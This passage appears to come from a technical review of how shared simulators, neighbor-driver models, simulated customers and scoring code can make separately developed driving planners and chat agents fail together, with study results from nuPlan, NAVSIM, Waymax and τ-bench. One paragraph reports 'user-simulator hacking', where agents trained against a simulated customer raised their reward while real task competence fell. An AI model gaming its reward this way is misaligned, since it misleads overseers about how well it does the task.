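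Policies trained in the same simulator can still disagree, because training on a hard problem often stops at a good policy rather than the best one, and chance affects which good policy it reaches. Singh trained two policies in each of nine versions of a simulator, and in every version either both walked or both failed. In a later series of 18 simulators, the first two policies disagreed in four. These policies had the same design and differed only by chance, so policies from separate companies would presumably disagree more often.

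### Why randomizing parameters does not add a missing behavior

The usual defense against simulator error is domain randomization. The developer draws new parameters for each training run, such as a different friction coefficient or a different delay, and looks for the policy that does best on average. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the goal as:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta; \xi)\big]$$

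Here $p$ is the distribution from which the developer draws the parameters. Randomization helps with errors of amount. In the experiments with the ball and the pole, policies trained with it mostly worked on the real devices, while policies trained without it almost never did. The proof behind those experiments shows that the simulation optimization bias shrinks on average as the number of sampled worlds grows. But the proof assumes that the real world is a world that $p$ can produce, and Muratore and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee this for a real system.

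Randomizing IDM's settings can't produce behavior that the model leaves out. Varying all of them would make traffic denser or looser, faster or slower. But no setting refers to a car in the next lane, so no combination of values produces a driver who speeds up because someone is trying to merge.

Randomization doesn't easily produce a driver who refuses to brake, either. In the earlier calculation, an IDM car with a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds braked at 16.4 m/s² when another car cut in. With a gap of 0.8 seconds it brakes at about 4.4 m/s², and with 2.5 seconds the formula gives 45 m/s², which is physically impossible. If the other settings stay the same, the car keeps its speed only with a time gap of about 0.3 seconds or less, which would make it tailgate every car it follows.

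The randomization ranges can themselves be a shared error. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) includes a case where the true value of a physical parameter was 2.0, but the randomization drew only from values between 0.5 and 1.5, so the policy never trained on the true value. If ten developers took those ranges from a common tool, all ten would miss the true value, even if each trained its policy on thousands of variations.

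Even a range that includes the right behavior may include too little of it. In the merging example from the first section, merging was the better choice as long as fewer than 1% of drivers refused to brake. If 0.5% of simulated drivers refuse and 2% of real ones do, the policy will encounter such drivers in training but still learn to push in. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a stricter counterexample, in which the policy with the best average across simulations breaks a safety limit in the real world even when every simulation is arbitrarily close to reality. This happens because the policy's risk is acceptable in each simulation but slightly too high in reality.

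Randomization can still help when a simulator omits something. A robot that has learned to withstand random pushes may also withstand a force that nobody modeled. But *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that randomizing the dynamics was not enough when engineers moved a walking policy to a real four-legged robot. They first had to improve the model of the motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain. Randomizing over wider ranges also makes policies overcautious. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) reports that teams have for this reason moved away from heavy randomization and toward one carefully measured simulator, a habit it calls "simulator lock-in". If several teams settle on the same simulator, they have less randomness to reduce the effect of its errors.

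Varying the behavior itself is a more promising method for neighbor models. Distelzweig and colleagues describe a system called GigaFlow that gives each simulated driver different priorities, so that some drive aggressively and others cautiously. They credit it with robust policies but note that training took ten days and 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. Someone still has to choose the range of priorities, and different developers could use the same range.

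### When a shared error does not lead to shared failures

The argument fails if the error is too small to change which action is best. If the simulator had misjudged squeezing by 5 points instead of 20, squeezing would have appeared worth 65 or 55, and all ten developers would have chosen to wait. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) found a real error of this sort in Reacher, a standard test in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. The program reported the arm's joint angles and fingertip position from slightly different moments. Everyone who used that release inherited the fault, but the mismatch was less than a millionth, which is very unlikely to have changed how any arm should move. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which a model accurate mainly around good policies led to better control than one equally accurate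 everywhere.

Developers may also correct the error with their own data. They can fit the randomization ranges to recordings from the real system before training, a method that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyzes, or train a second network to adjust the simulator's predictions. They can also build the simulator from their own recordings, as comma.ai did for the steering policy in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025). If only three of the ten developers fix the error, the controllers of the other seven will still choose wrongly together half the time.

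Private data may not help, because they too can lack the behavior that matters, as the recording without falls did. A correction can even do harm. Singh took a simulator in which policies learned to walk and adjusted 18 copies of it to data from the physics model in which the policies would later run. All 18 then predicted the robot's next movements more accurately, so a company that checked only short-range accuracy would have approved every correction. But in 13 of the copies, most of the policies trained afterwards failed.

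The remaining exception is policies that use different parts of the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a wall through one small, windy gap. An error about the wind in the gap affects only agents that need to cross. Similarly, a bad model of merging drivers would affect a robotaxi on a busy freeway but hardly affect a shuttle on a closed campus. This exception protects companies less when they build the same product, because training draws their policies toward the same faulty part of the simulator, where a maneuver is overrated.

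## Standard models of other drivers and users

Replacing only the shared neighbor model in a simulator is the simplest way to see how much planners depend on it. Two research groups did this with nuPlan in the autumn of 2025. Each replaced the IDM cars with cars driven by a network trained on recorded traffic, then reran planners that other groups had built. Scores changed in both studies, but several planners gained in one and lost in the other.

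### Replacing IDM with SMART

Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, the network mentioned in the first section. SMART divides movement into half-second pieces and chooses each car's next piece from a vocabulary of 1,024, much as a language model chooses the next piece of text. They trained a small version, with 7 million adjustable numbers, on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. Every half second, the simulator gives SMART the current scene and the previous second of movement, so SMART's cars can respond to the planner's car even when it is in another lane.

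The experiment covered 13 planners and a replay of the human driver's recorded path. Hagedorn and colleagues used the versions that the planners' developers had released, none of which had been trained in traffic simulated by SMART. The main test set, Val14, contains 1,090 scenarios of 14 types, most of them fairly easy. Test14-hard contains about 280 difficult scenarios. Another 30 scenarios, all lane changes, came from interPlan, whose makers add cars to recorded scenes to make the traffic denser.

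On Val14, the IDM planner stayed at 77 points out of 100. The other 12 planners lost between 2 and 8 points, and the human replay lost 4. The table gives the average change for each type of planner. Imitation planners learn to copy recorded human drivers, and hybrids combine a learned network with written rules. Jaeger and colleagues trained the CaRL planner by reinforcement learning.

| Type of planner | Number tested | Change on Val14 | Change on Test14-hard |
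|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Hybrid | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Imitation | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Reinforcement learning (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic hurts imitation planners in simple scenarios and rule-based planners in hard ones. The claim about rule-based planners depends on the plain IDM planner alone, which lost nothing on Val14 and 7 points on the hard set. PDM-Closed, which tries out several IDM paths and follows the best, lost more on Val14 (4 points) than on the hard set (2 points).

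They also broke the Val14 scores into their components. The learned planners scored worse on time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions. Their scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit changed little, as expected, since these depend less on what other drivers do. They attribute the declines to IDM cars leaving large gaps and giving way early, which makes a planner look safer and quicker than it is.

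But IDM does not inflate planners' scores in every scenario. In lane changes and in turns from a standstill, many planners' scores fell less under SMART, and some rose, because SMART's cars take account of vehicles in the next lane. The IDM planner's score rose by as much as 12% in some scenario types. Its unchanged average on Val14 presumably combines gains in these scenarios with losses in others. The same neighbor model can therefore make one maneuver look too safe and another too dangerous.

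The planners' order barely changed when SMART neighbors replaced IDM neighbors. PDM-Closed, PDM-Hybrid (a relative with a learned component) and CaRL all scored 93 on Val14 with IDM. With SMART they scored 89, 89 and 90 and were still the top three. Only two planners, both near the bottom, clearly swapped places. The main effect on this set was that nearly all the scores fell together, although Hagedorn and colleagues say that IDM distorts rankings. A shared error in the old neighbor model would produce such a drop, but so would new traffic that is harder for everyone.

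### How far CaRL depends on its training neighbors

With SMART neighbors, CaRL ranked first on both Val14 and the hard set, where it led PDM-Closed by 8 points. But in the densest lane changes, its score fell from 66 with IDM neighbors to 29 with SMART neighbors, while the IDM planner scored 53 and PDM-Closed 46 with SMART neighbors. Hagedorn and colleagues take this drop as a sign that CaRL is sensitive to the traffic it trained in.

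That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The result comes from ten scenarios, so one scenario that drops from full marks to zero lowers the average by 10 points. With IDM neighbors, CaRL scored 38 in medium traffic and 66 in dense traffic. A higher score in denser traffic is strange and suggests a lot of noise. With SMART neighbors, CaRL scored 6 points higher than with IDM in light traffic and 11 points higher in medium traffic. It had also spent about half of its training among replayed cars, so it hadn't trained only with IDM neighbors.

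Some planners trained on recordings rather than among IDM cars fell even further in the same ten scenarios. DTPP, a hybrid, dropped from 73 to 24, and two imitation planners, GC-PGP and PlanCNN, dropped from 61 to zero. Hagedorn and colleagues note that a lane change is often impossible at this density because SMART's drivers leave no room. The rule-based planners lost less, partly because they sometimes didn't change lanes at all. So CaRL can fail badly in unfamiliar traffic, but these results don't show that training with IDM cars was the reason.

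A comparison by Jaeger and colleagues is more informative because it covers 1,118 scenarios and both kinds of traffic that CaRL trained with. CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed neighbors and 90.6 with IDM neighbors. Two imitation planners that had trained only on recorded traffic did much worse with IDM neighbors. Diffusion Planner fell from 89.6 to 82.7 and PlanTF from 84.6 to 76.1. Learned planners apparently do best with the kinds of neighbors they trained with. But these planners also differ in other ways, so the Waymax experiment from the first section is still cleaner evidence, because it used the same planner trained twice with different neighbors. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training CaRL among SMART's cars, which would be a direct test.

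*DriveZero* (2026) describes DriveRL, a planner from another team. It trains in nuPlan on the same mixture of neighbors as CaRL, with equal shares of log replay and IDM traffic, and its nuPlan tests use the same two kinds of traffic. DriveRL and CaRL have different networks and code, but neither trained in nuPlan with simulated drivers who negotiate over a gap. A high score in those tests can't show how either planner would respond to such a driver.

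### Replacing IDM with a diffusion model

Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, nuPlan-R, around a diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible set of movements remains. It repeats this as the scene changes, so its cars can react to the planner.

Only some cars react, however. For each neighbor $i$, the program calculates how strongly it interacts with the planner's car:

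$$I_i = w_d\,e^{-d_i/d_0} + w_v\,\frac{|v_i|}{\max|v|} + w_h\,(1-|\cos\Delta\theta_i|)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the planner's car, $v_i$ the relative velocity, $\Delta\theta_i$ the difference in heading, and $d_0$ a distance threshold. The three $w$ values are weights. The diffusion model controls the few cars with the highest scores, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. Peng and colleagues did this to save computation and to keep the traffic from becoming unrealistic.

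Under this formula, a car that travels alongside in the next lane at the same speed scores only for being close, because it has no relative velocity and no difference in heading. A car crossing the road ahead scores on all three terms. Depending on the weights, the driver whose cooperation matters most in a merge could therefore be one of those who just follow the recording.

Peng and colleagues tested eight planners and a human replay. On the hard set, the rule-based and hybrid planners lost points: PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33 and PDM-Hybrid from 76.07 to 67.44. Four of the five learned planners gained points. PlanTF gained the most, rising from 60.34 to 73.41 and moving from fifth place to second. RasterModel, the other learned planner, lost about a point. The changes were smaller on an easier, randomly chosen set, where PDM-Closed lost 1 point and PlanTF gained 6.

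They concluded that rule-based planners had benefited from IDM's simplicity and that nuPlan-R is a fairer test of how planners interact with other drivers. Hagedorn and colleagues had found that PlanTF's scores fell on both of their main test sets.

### Why the two studies disagree

The table compares the results on the hard set for the human replay and the planners that both studies tested in a similar form.

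| | SMART study: with IDM | With SMART | Diffusion study: with IDM | With diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replay | 69 | 64 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 41 | 42.80 | 46.13 |

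The two studies agree to within about a point with IDM neighbors, so almost all of their disagreement comes from the replacement neighbors. Because neither group tested the other's model, any explanation of the difference is an inference.

The human replay repeats a recorded drive and can't react to anything, so it does well only when its neighbors behave roughly as they did in the recording. On Val14, Jaeger and colleagues measured a score of 93.5 for it with replayed neighbors and 80.3 with IDM neighbors. The drive was the same in both tests, but the IDM cars ended up in places where the recorded cars had not been. In nuPlan-R, the human replay scored 94.25 on the random set, about what one would expect if the neighbors were repeating the recording.

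The planners' scores also support this. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the same planners with replayed neighbors. The next table compares its results on the hard set with those of Peng and colleagues.

| Planner | IDM neighbors | Diffusion neighbors | Replayed neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 | 65.08 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.07 | 67.44 | 65.99 |
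| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 | 69.70 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 | 75.99 |
| GC-PGP | 42.80 | 46.13 | 43.22 |

Every score with diffusion neighbors is closer to the log-replay score than to the IDM score. On the random set, the first four planners' diffusion and log-replay scores differ by less than a point. Simply replacing IDM with neighbors that repeat the recording might therefore have produced much of the change that nuPlan-R did.

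The design of nuPlan-R makes this plausible. Most of its cars may follow the recording, depending on how many the program selects. The diffusion model also receives each selected car's goal with little noise added. If the goals come from the recording, as seems likely, then even the cars that react head where the recorded cars went. SMART controls all the simulated vehicles without such goals. In one scene from Hagedorn and colleagues, a SMART car turns right and stops at the side of the road.

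An imitation planner learns from recorded scenes, so it should do well in traffic that stays close to them. This would explain why PlanTF and Diffusion Planner gained in one study and lost in the other. Peng and colleagues instead argue that the learned planners handle interactions better. Average scores can't distinguish the two explanations, but comparing the planners in scenes where they depart from the human's path would help, since familiarity with the recording should matter less there.

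The selection of the hard scenarios is a weaker explanation. Test14-hard contains the 20 scenarios of each type, out of 100 tested, on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. This disadvantages PDM-Closed and related planners relative to planners with other weaknesses, and it may account for some of PlanTF's lead over them in nuPlan-R. But both studies used this set, and PlanTF also gained on the random set.

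It is hard to say which of the two neighbor models is closer to real traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues cite a Waymo contest in which SMART scored 0.76 for realism and IDM scored 0.62. SMART was much better at staying within the map but no better at reproducing speeds and accelerations. Peng and colleagues found that the distribution of times to collision in their simulated traffic was much closer to the recordings than IDM's was. Both groups checked their models against recorded traffic, but no recording shows how other drivers would have responded when a planner does something the human driver didn't do. Simulators need reactive neighbors for those moments.

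### A better standard neighbor is still one model

Hagedorn and colleagues proposed SMART as nuPlan's new standard in October 2025, and Peng and colleagues proposed nuPlan-R in November. On the hard set, PDM-Closed beats PlanTF 74 to 58 when tested with SMART but loses 67 to 73 when tested with nuPlan-R's diffusion model, so a developer's choice between them would depend on the standard. If the whole field adopted either one, it would push all developers toward the same choice, and their products would share any error behind it. More realistic neighbors should make such errors smaller or rarer, but wouldn't make them independent.

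A learned neighbor can also pick up faults from its data. Peng and colleagues measured collisions among the surrounding cars and found a rate of 0.40% in the recordings. Real crashes are much rarer, so most of these are probably cars whose recorded outlines overlap because the labeling software misplaced them. The rate was 0.17% with IDM but 0.44% with the diffusion model, which may have learned from the data that cars sometimes pass through each other.

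The ranking of planners changed again with a third kind of neighbor. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added people and vehicles controlled by a language model to more than 230 nuPlan scenes. Each received a role in plain words and chose from a set of actions, such as getting into a car or picking up an object. In the scenes most likely to end in a collision, PDM-Hybrid (0.651) and PDM-Closed (0.644) had the highest overall scores. PlanTF (0.380) and Diffusion Planner (0.373), the two best planners in nuPlan-R's hard set, scored below the plain IDM planner (0.409).

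These scenes and their scoring differ from nuPlan-R's, so this test doesn't repeat the same measurement. The neighbors in this part of the test were also less lifelike than the description suggests. Gu and colleagues generated the movements of the actors controlled by the language model in advance and replayed them, to avoid running the model again for every planner. IDM still drove the ordinary vehicles, which may have helped the PDM planners, since they are built on IDM. The language model ran live in a second set of scenes, where testing the IDM planner took 15.1 hours, compared with 1.5 hours on the first set. In a separate check of ten scenario types, the actors carried out their assigned behavior 88.9% of the time, so this model also makes mistakes.

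Developers sometimes deliberately adapt a planner to the standard neighbor model. The planner in *Driving is a Game* uses a learned network to predict what other drivers will do, but the network predicted IDM cars poorly, and assuming that each car would keep its current speed and direction worked better. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses this assumption to discard unsafe paths. Among IDM cars on the hard set, it scored 83.00, against 79.57 for the original. They explain the change in the paper and used the original for tests with SMART. A company that did the same in a private simulator would be building an assumption about simulated drivers into its product, and any competitor using IDM would have the same reason to do so.

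Testing against several neighbor models makes this harder. The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* by Distelzweig and colleagues includes IDM, SMART, learned drivers with aggressive, normal or cautious styles, and a mixture in which each car gets its own style. The styles all come from one network, so they may still share some of its errors.

None of these studies reports whether planners fail in the same scenarios. Peng and colleagues come closest, because they publish the share of scenarios in which each planner avoided a score of zero. In their hard set of 272 scenarios, those shares correspond to 52 failures for PDM-Closed and 56 for PlanTF. If the failures were independent, the two planners would fail together in about 11 scenarios, but the published shares are compatible with any number from 0 to 52. The scores that fell together when SMART replaced IDM are also averages. They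 are consistent with a shared weakness, but the planners may have lost points in different scenarios.

### Simulated users for language-model agents

Developers of software agents that chat with people face a similar problem. An agent that handles returns or changes flights has to be tested in conversation, and hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model simulate the customer.

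τ-bench, a common test of this kind, has 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. The neighbor model here is a simulated customer, which receives a short description of what to ask for. The agent talks to the customer and looks up and changes records. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

Replacing the simulated customer changes the agent's score, just as replacing the drivers changed the planners' scores. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer in the shopping tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the other two models in between.

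Researchers have also tested language-model agents, but not planners, with real people in place of simulated ones. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer and ran all 165 tasks three times, with different participants each time. They then gave the same agent, GPT-5.2, the same tasks with 31 simulated customers.

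The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. The table compares how GPT-4o and the human participants behaved as customers.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
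| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once, so the agent had less need to ask for them, and they complained less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, which resembles the easy traffic of IDM cars that yield early.

The simulators tended to err in the same direction, which is what matters most for correlated failure. They were too cooperative and too uniform, and this tendency appeared broadly across the 31 models, which came from many developers. Two companies that simulate customers with models from different makers are therefore less protected against shared errors than they might expect. On an index that combines behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, the best simulator matched people at 76.0 out of 100, while one group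 of people matched another at 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and the small GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human did not solve the problem. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' poor grasp of the task instructions. Zhou and colleagues' first attempt to write better instructions also failed. When they told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

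The human side of the comparison also has a weakness, because the participants were paid to act out a problem they didn't have, and a person with a lost order may be less patient. The automatic check is a poor guide to satisfaction too, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. This affects the absolute figures more than the comparison, because the same check graded conversations with both kinds of customer.

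### Different customers reveal different failures

Seshadri and colleagues also tested their agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They measured each task's difficulty by running it five times with a simulated customer, and chose 18 shopping tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The difference is only about 5 points because larger errors partly cancel. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

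Some of the first error is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at the lowest level were not impossible. Chance is a less obvious explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level contains only three tasks.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second, and among people aged 55 and over the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. If many companies tested with similar simulated customers, their agents could all serve the same group badly without any of their tests showing it. This is a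 prediction, because the study used only one agent.

The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of those with people. Human customers more often caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. A developer who fixed every failure found in simulation would mostly be correcting the agent's own mistakes, and would seldom see how it handles a confused customer. This is a blind spot in the sense of the first section, and every agent that passed the standard test would still have it.

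### Training agents with simulated users

An error in a simulated customer can do more damage in training than in testing, because the agent can learn to exploit it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". In its experiment, agents were trained by reinforcement learning in conversations with a customer played by one language model. When the customer's replies were nearly deterministic, the agent's training reward suggested superior learning, but its actual competence at the tasks declined. Its performance held up when the replies varied more. The agent had apparently adapted to one model's patterns of speech, and other developers' agents could do the same if trained with that model.

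Training with better simulated customers can improve agents. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a customer model trained on human conversations and rewarded for showing 13 patterns of realistic behavior at suitable moments. In tests with nine other user models, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer. This shows that the agents had not just adapted to the customer model they trained with. But all nine test customers were also simulated, and simulated customers can share a bias toward cooperation, so the result is weaker evidence of how the agents would do with people.

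*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) includes a test with people. A program searched for ways to generate varied customer personalities, judged by how human the customers seemed and how much of the range of real conversations they covered. Annotators who didn't know which customers were real took the simulated ones for humans 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as with ordinary simulators. Agents trained with these customers completed tasks with live users 23% more successfully than the default agents. The personality generator works as an add-on to existing simulators, so many developers could adopt it easily. If they did, their agents would probably all improve, but they would all lack practice with any kind of customer the generator never produces.

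## Shared test scenarios and scoring rules

When researchers replaced nuPlan's neighbor model, they could see the effect because the scoring code stayed the same. A fault in the scoring code is harder to notice because the same code scores every planner.

### A numerical fault in NAVSIM's scorer

NAVSIM, the benchmark in which a planner commits to a four-second path, had such a fault in at least one software setup. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) exposed it with Ignore-All, a planner that should do badly because it receives the car's current speed but no information about the route or other road users. It drives straight ahead and sets its speed by IDM's formula for an empty road. Over 12,146 scenes, it scored 79.6 out of 100, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0.

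To score a path, NAVSIM discards the path's original speeds and solves a system of linear equations to find new speeds and curvatures that fit the positions. It then simulates a car following the fitted path and scores this rollout on criteria such as collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane.

The fault was in the fitting step, where NAVSIM solves the equations with a standard pseudoinverse routine from a numerical library. With the library versions in NAVSIM's public instructions, the routine could return badly wrong values. Wei and colleagues saved the equations from one case and solved them in several ways. The correct initial speed was about 12.5 m/s and the largest acceleration about 1 m/s², but the faulty setup returned −491 m/s and roughly 306,000 m/s². In a set of 32 scenes, the typical planned path ended about 20 meters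 ahead, but the simulated car ended up 5 kilometers away.

The recorded human drive goes through the same fitting step, so the simulated human left the road too. NAVSIM has a forgiveness rule for cases where the human broke a rule, perhaps by crossing a lane line to pass a parked truck. If the human fails a check, the planner automatically passes it:

$$\tilde m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_j(T(x_r)) = 0 \\ m_j(T(x_a)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

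Here $x_a$ is the planner's path, $x_r$ is the human's, and $T$ is the fitting and simulation applied to both paths. The mark for check $j$ is $m_j$, from 0 to 1, and $\tilde m_j$ is the mark that counts toward the score. If $T$ distorts the human's path so much that it fails check $j$, the planner gets full marks on that check whatever its own path.

The rule turned Ignore-All's failures into passes in 99.98% of scenes for staying on the road, 99.98% for direction and 99.92% for lane keeping. It changed the collision score in only 2.4% of scenes, because a car that travels far off the road rarely hits anything.

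This may also be why Ignore-All came first. The fault typically put its simulated paths 68 kilometers from the planned ones, compared with 7 kilometers for the human replay and 4 for PDM-Closed. At-fault collisions were less common the farther the cars strayed. The scorer recorded them in 4.9% of scenes for Ignore-All, 10.7% for the human replay and 16.7% for PDM-Closed.

| Planner | Faulty setup | Same, without forgiveness | Shared fitting step bypassed |
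|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 0.00 | 13.3 |
| Follows the route, ignores other road users | 79.2 | not tested | 45.1 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 0.00 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive (a learned planner) | 73.7 | not tested | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 0.09 | 86.2 |

The same breakdown produced believable scores between 67 and 80 with forgiveness, but almost zero without it. Anyone who saw the near-zero scores would have looked for a bug.

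Wei and colleagues bypassed the fitting step by calculating speeds directly from the change in position between points, for both the planner and the human. They also tried smaller repairs on 450 scenes with forgiveness left on. When they changed only the routine that solves the equations, the human replay beat Ignore-All by 62.8 to 43.9 with one replacement and by 66.1 to 45.7 with another. When they used newer libraries and left NAVSIM's own code unchanged, it won by 98.8 to 12.5. The fault clearly caused the reversal, but the correct scores are less clear because Ignore-All's score varies so much between repairs.

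They also checked two more ordinary explanations for Ignore-All's win: that the simulated traffic made way for it, and that the score gave the wrong weight to each check. Ignore-All also beat the human replay, 79.2 to 73.3, when the other cars repeated their recorded paths and so could not make way. In 574 scenes with a car close ahead, no choice of weights put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points ahead of Ignore-All, because the marks no longer contained the information needed to separate them.

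The audit covers one version of NAVSIM with one set of libraries on one type of processor. Wei and colleagues scored the planners in a single stage and draw no conclusion about the official leaderboard. Published papers rarely state their library versions, so nobody knows how many results the fault affected. At least one published result seems sound, because Wei and colleagues rescored a public set of planned paths with the newer libraries and got 41.74, against a published score of 41.7. The faulty setup gave 0.0, possibly because that test had a second stage of artificial scenes with no recorded human driver, where forgiveness could not mask the fault.

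There is no sign that a developer chose a planner because of this fault. But two laboratories with the same installation would both have been unable to tell whether their planners stayed on the road, no matter how different the planners were. Comparing the planners with a human would not have helped, because the same code processed the human's path.

A planner like Ignore-All is an easy way to check any score meant to reward attention to other road users. If it beats planners that can see other cars, something is wrong with the score. A score should rank such a planner last, but one that does can still be wrong in other ways. Wei and colleagues also recommend that researchers report their library versions and how often forgiveness changed a mark.

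### Scores that reward copying the recorded driver

A scoring rule can use the recorded drive to penalize a planner as well as to excuse one, as NAVSIM's forgiveness rule does. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues showed this in July 2026 in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. They built W-SQP, a planner that calculates a new path ten times a second and puts safety ahead of traffic rules, comfort and efficiency. They ran it in Waymax on 150 complex scenarios with IDM neighbors and scored it on 25 rules of their own.

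Two of the 25 rules measure how far the car is from where the human driver was at the same moment. The car breaks one if it is more than 2.4 meters away, and the other if it is more than 4 meters away or its heading differs by more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). A replay of the human drive necessarily scores 100% on both.

Hajieghrary and colleagues give the example of two cars on an empty two-lane road. They drive at the same speed and equally smoothly, but the first uses the lane that the human used and the second uses the next lane. Only the second car loses points, although it drives just as well.

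Let $c_r(\pi)$ be the percentage score of planner $\pi$ on rule $r$, $w_r$ the rule's weight, and $C$ the weighted total. Let $\pi_\star$ be the human replay. The gap between the replay and the planner then splits into two parts:

$$C(\pi_\star) - C(\pi) = \sum_{r \in \text{recording}} w_r\,\big(100 - c_r(\pi)\big) + \sum_{r \in \text{other}} w_r\,\big(c_r(\pi_\star) - c_r(\pi)\big)$$

The sum over the rules tied to the recording is the planner's penalty for driving differently from the human, and it is never negative. The sum over the other rules can have either sign, so a planner can drive better than the human on those rules and still get a lower total score.

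The table shows how three planners differed from the human replay, in percentage points. The other seven rules mostly concern comfort.

| Planner | Two rules tied to the recording | Sixteen safety and traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| W-SQP | −10.1 | −0.04 |
| A planner modeled on PDM-Closed | −32.1 | −2.2 |
| Simple route follower with IDM | −67.0 | −1.9 |

The last two planners are almost equal on safety and traffic rules but 35 points apart on resemblance to the human. The choice of rules can also change which driver scores better. When scored on all 25 rules, with differences of up to half a point counted as ties, W-SQP did worse than the human replay in 44 scenarios and better in 32. On the sixteen safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

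Still, straying from the human's path can reflect worse driving. W-SQP's average of −0.04 includes losses of 2 to 3 points on three rules: avoiding surfaces that cars can't cross, staying on the road and obeying the speed limit. These losses averaged 4.8 points in the half of the scenarios where W-SQP strayed farthest from the recording and were zero in the other half. Some of its gains may be artifacts too. W-SQP kept a better following distance than the replay, but a replayed human can't react to the simulated cars around it.

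The size of the penalty depends on this set of rules, one data set and IDM traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues also point out that nuPlan's closed-loop score and Waymax's metrics already keep terms tied to the recording out of any total. This weakens their suggestion that such terms explain part of the score changes when other groups replaced nuPlan's IDM neighbors, because those groups used nuPlan's closed-loop score.

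A common score that rewards similarity to a recorded driver pushes developers toward planners that behave alike. A planner that merges later than the recorded driver, or picks a different gap, loses points even if its choice is equally safe. Over time this could remove some of the variety that keeps separate products from failing together, although no one has measured that effect.

### Reflective clothing and the standard dummy

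Track tests of automatic braking also use a neighbor model, a dummy that engineers pull across the road in front of a car. The standard adult dummy wears a black shirt and blue pants. Kidd and Spivey (2024) tried other clothes in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. Their study is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

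Three cars from the 2023 model year approached an adult-sized dummy at 40 km/h in the dark. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to make a person's movements easier to see. The road was either unlit or lit by light towers at one of two levels. The table shows how much each car slowed down.

| Dummy and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester (all but one trial) |
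|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no road lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, low beams, road lighting | somewhat | more than without lighting | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |
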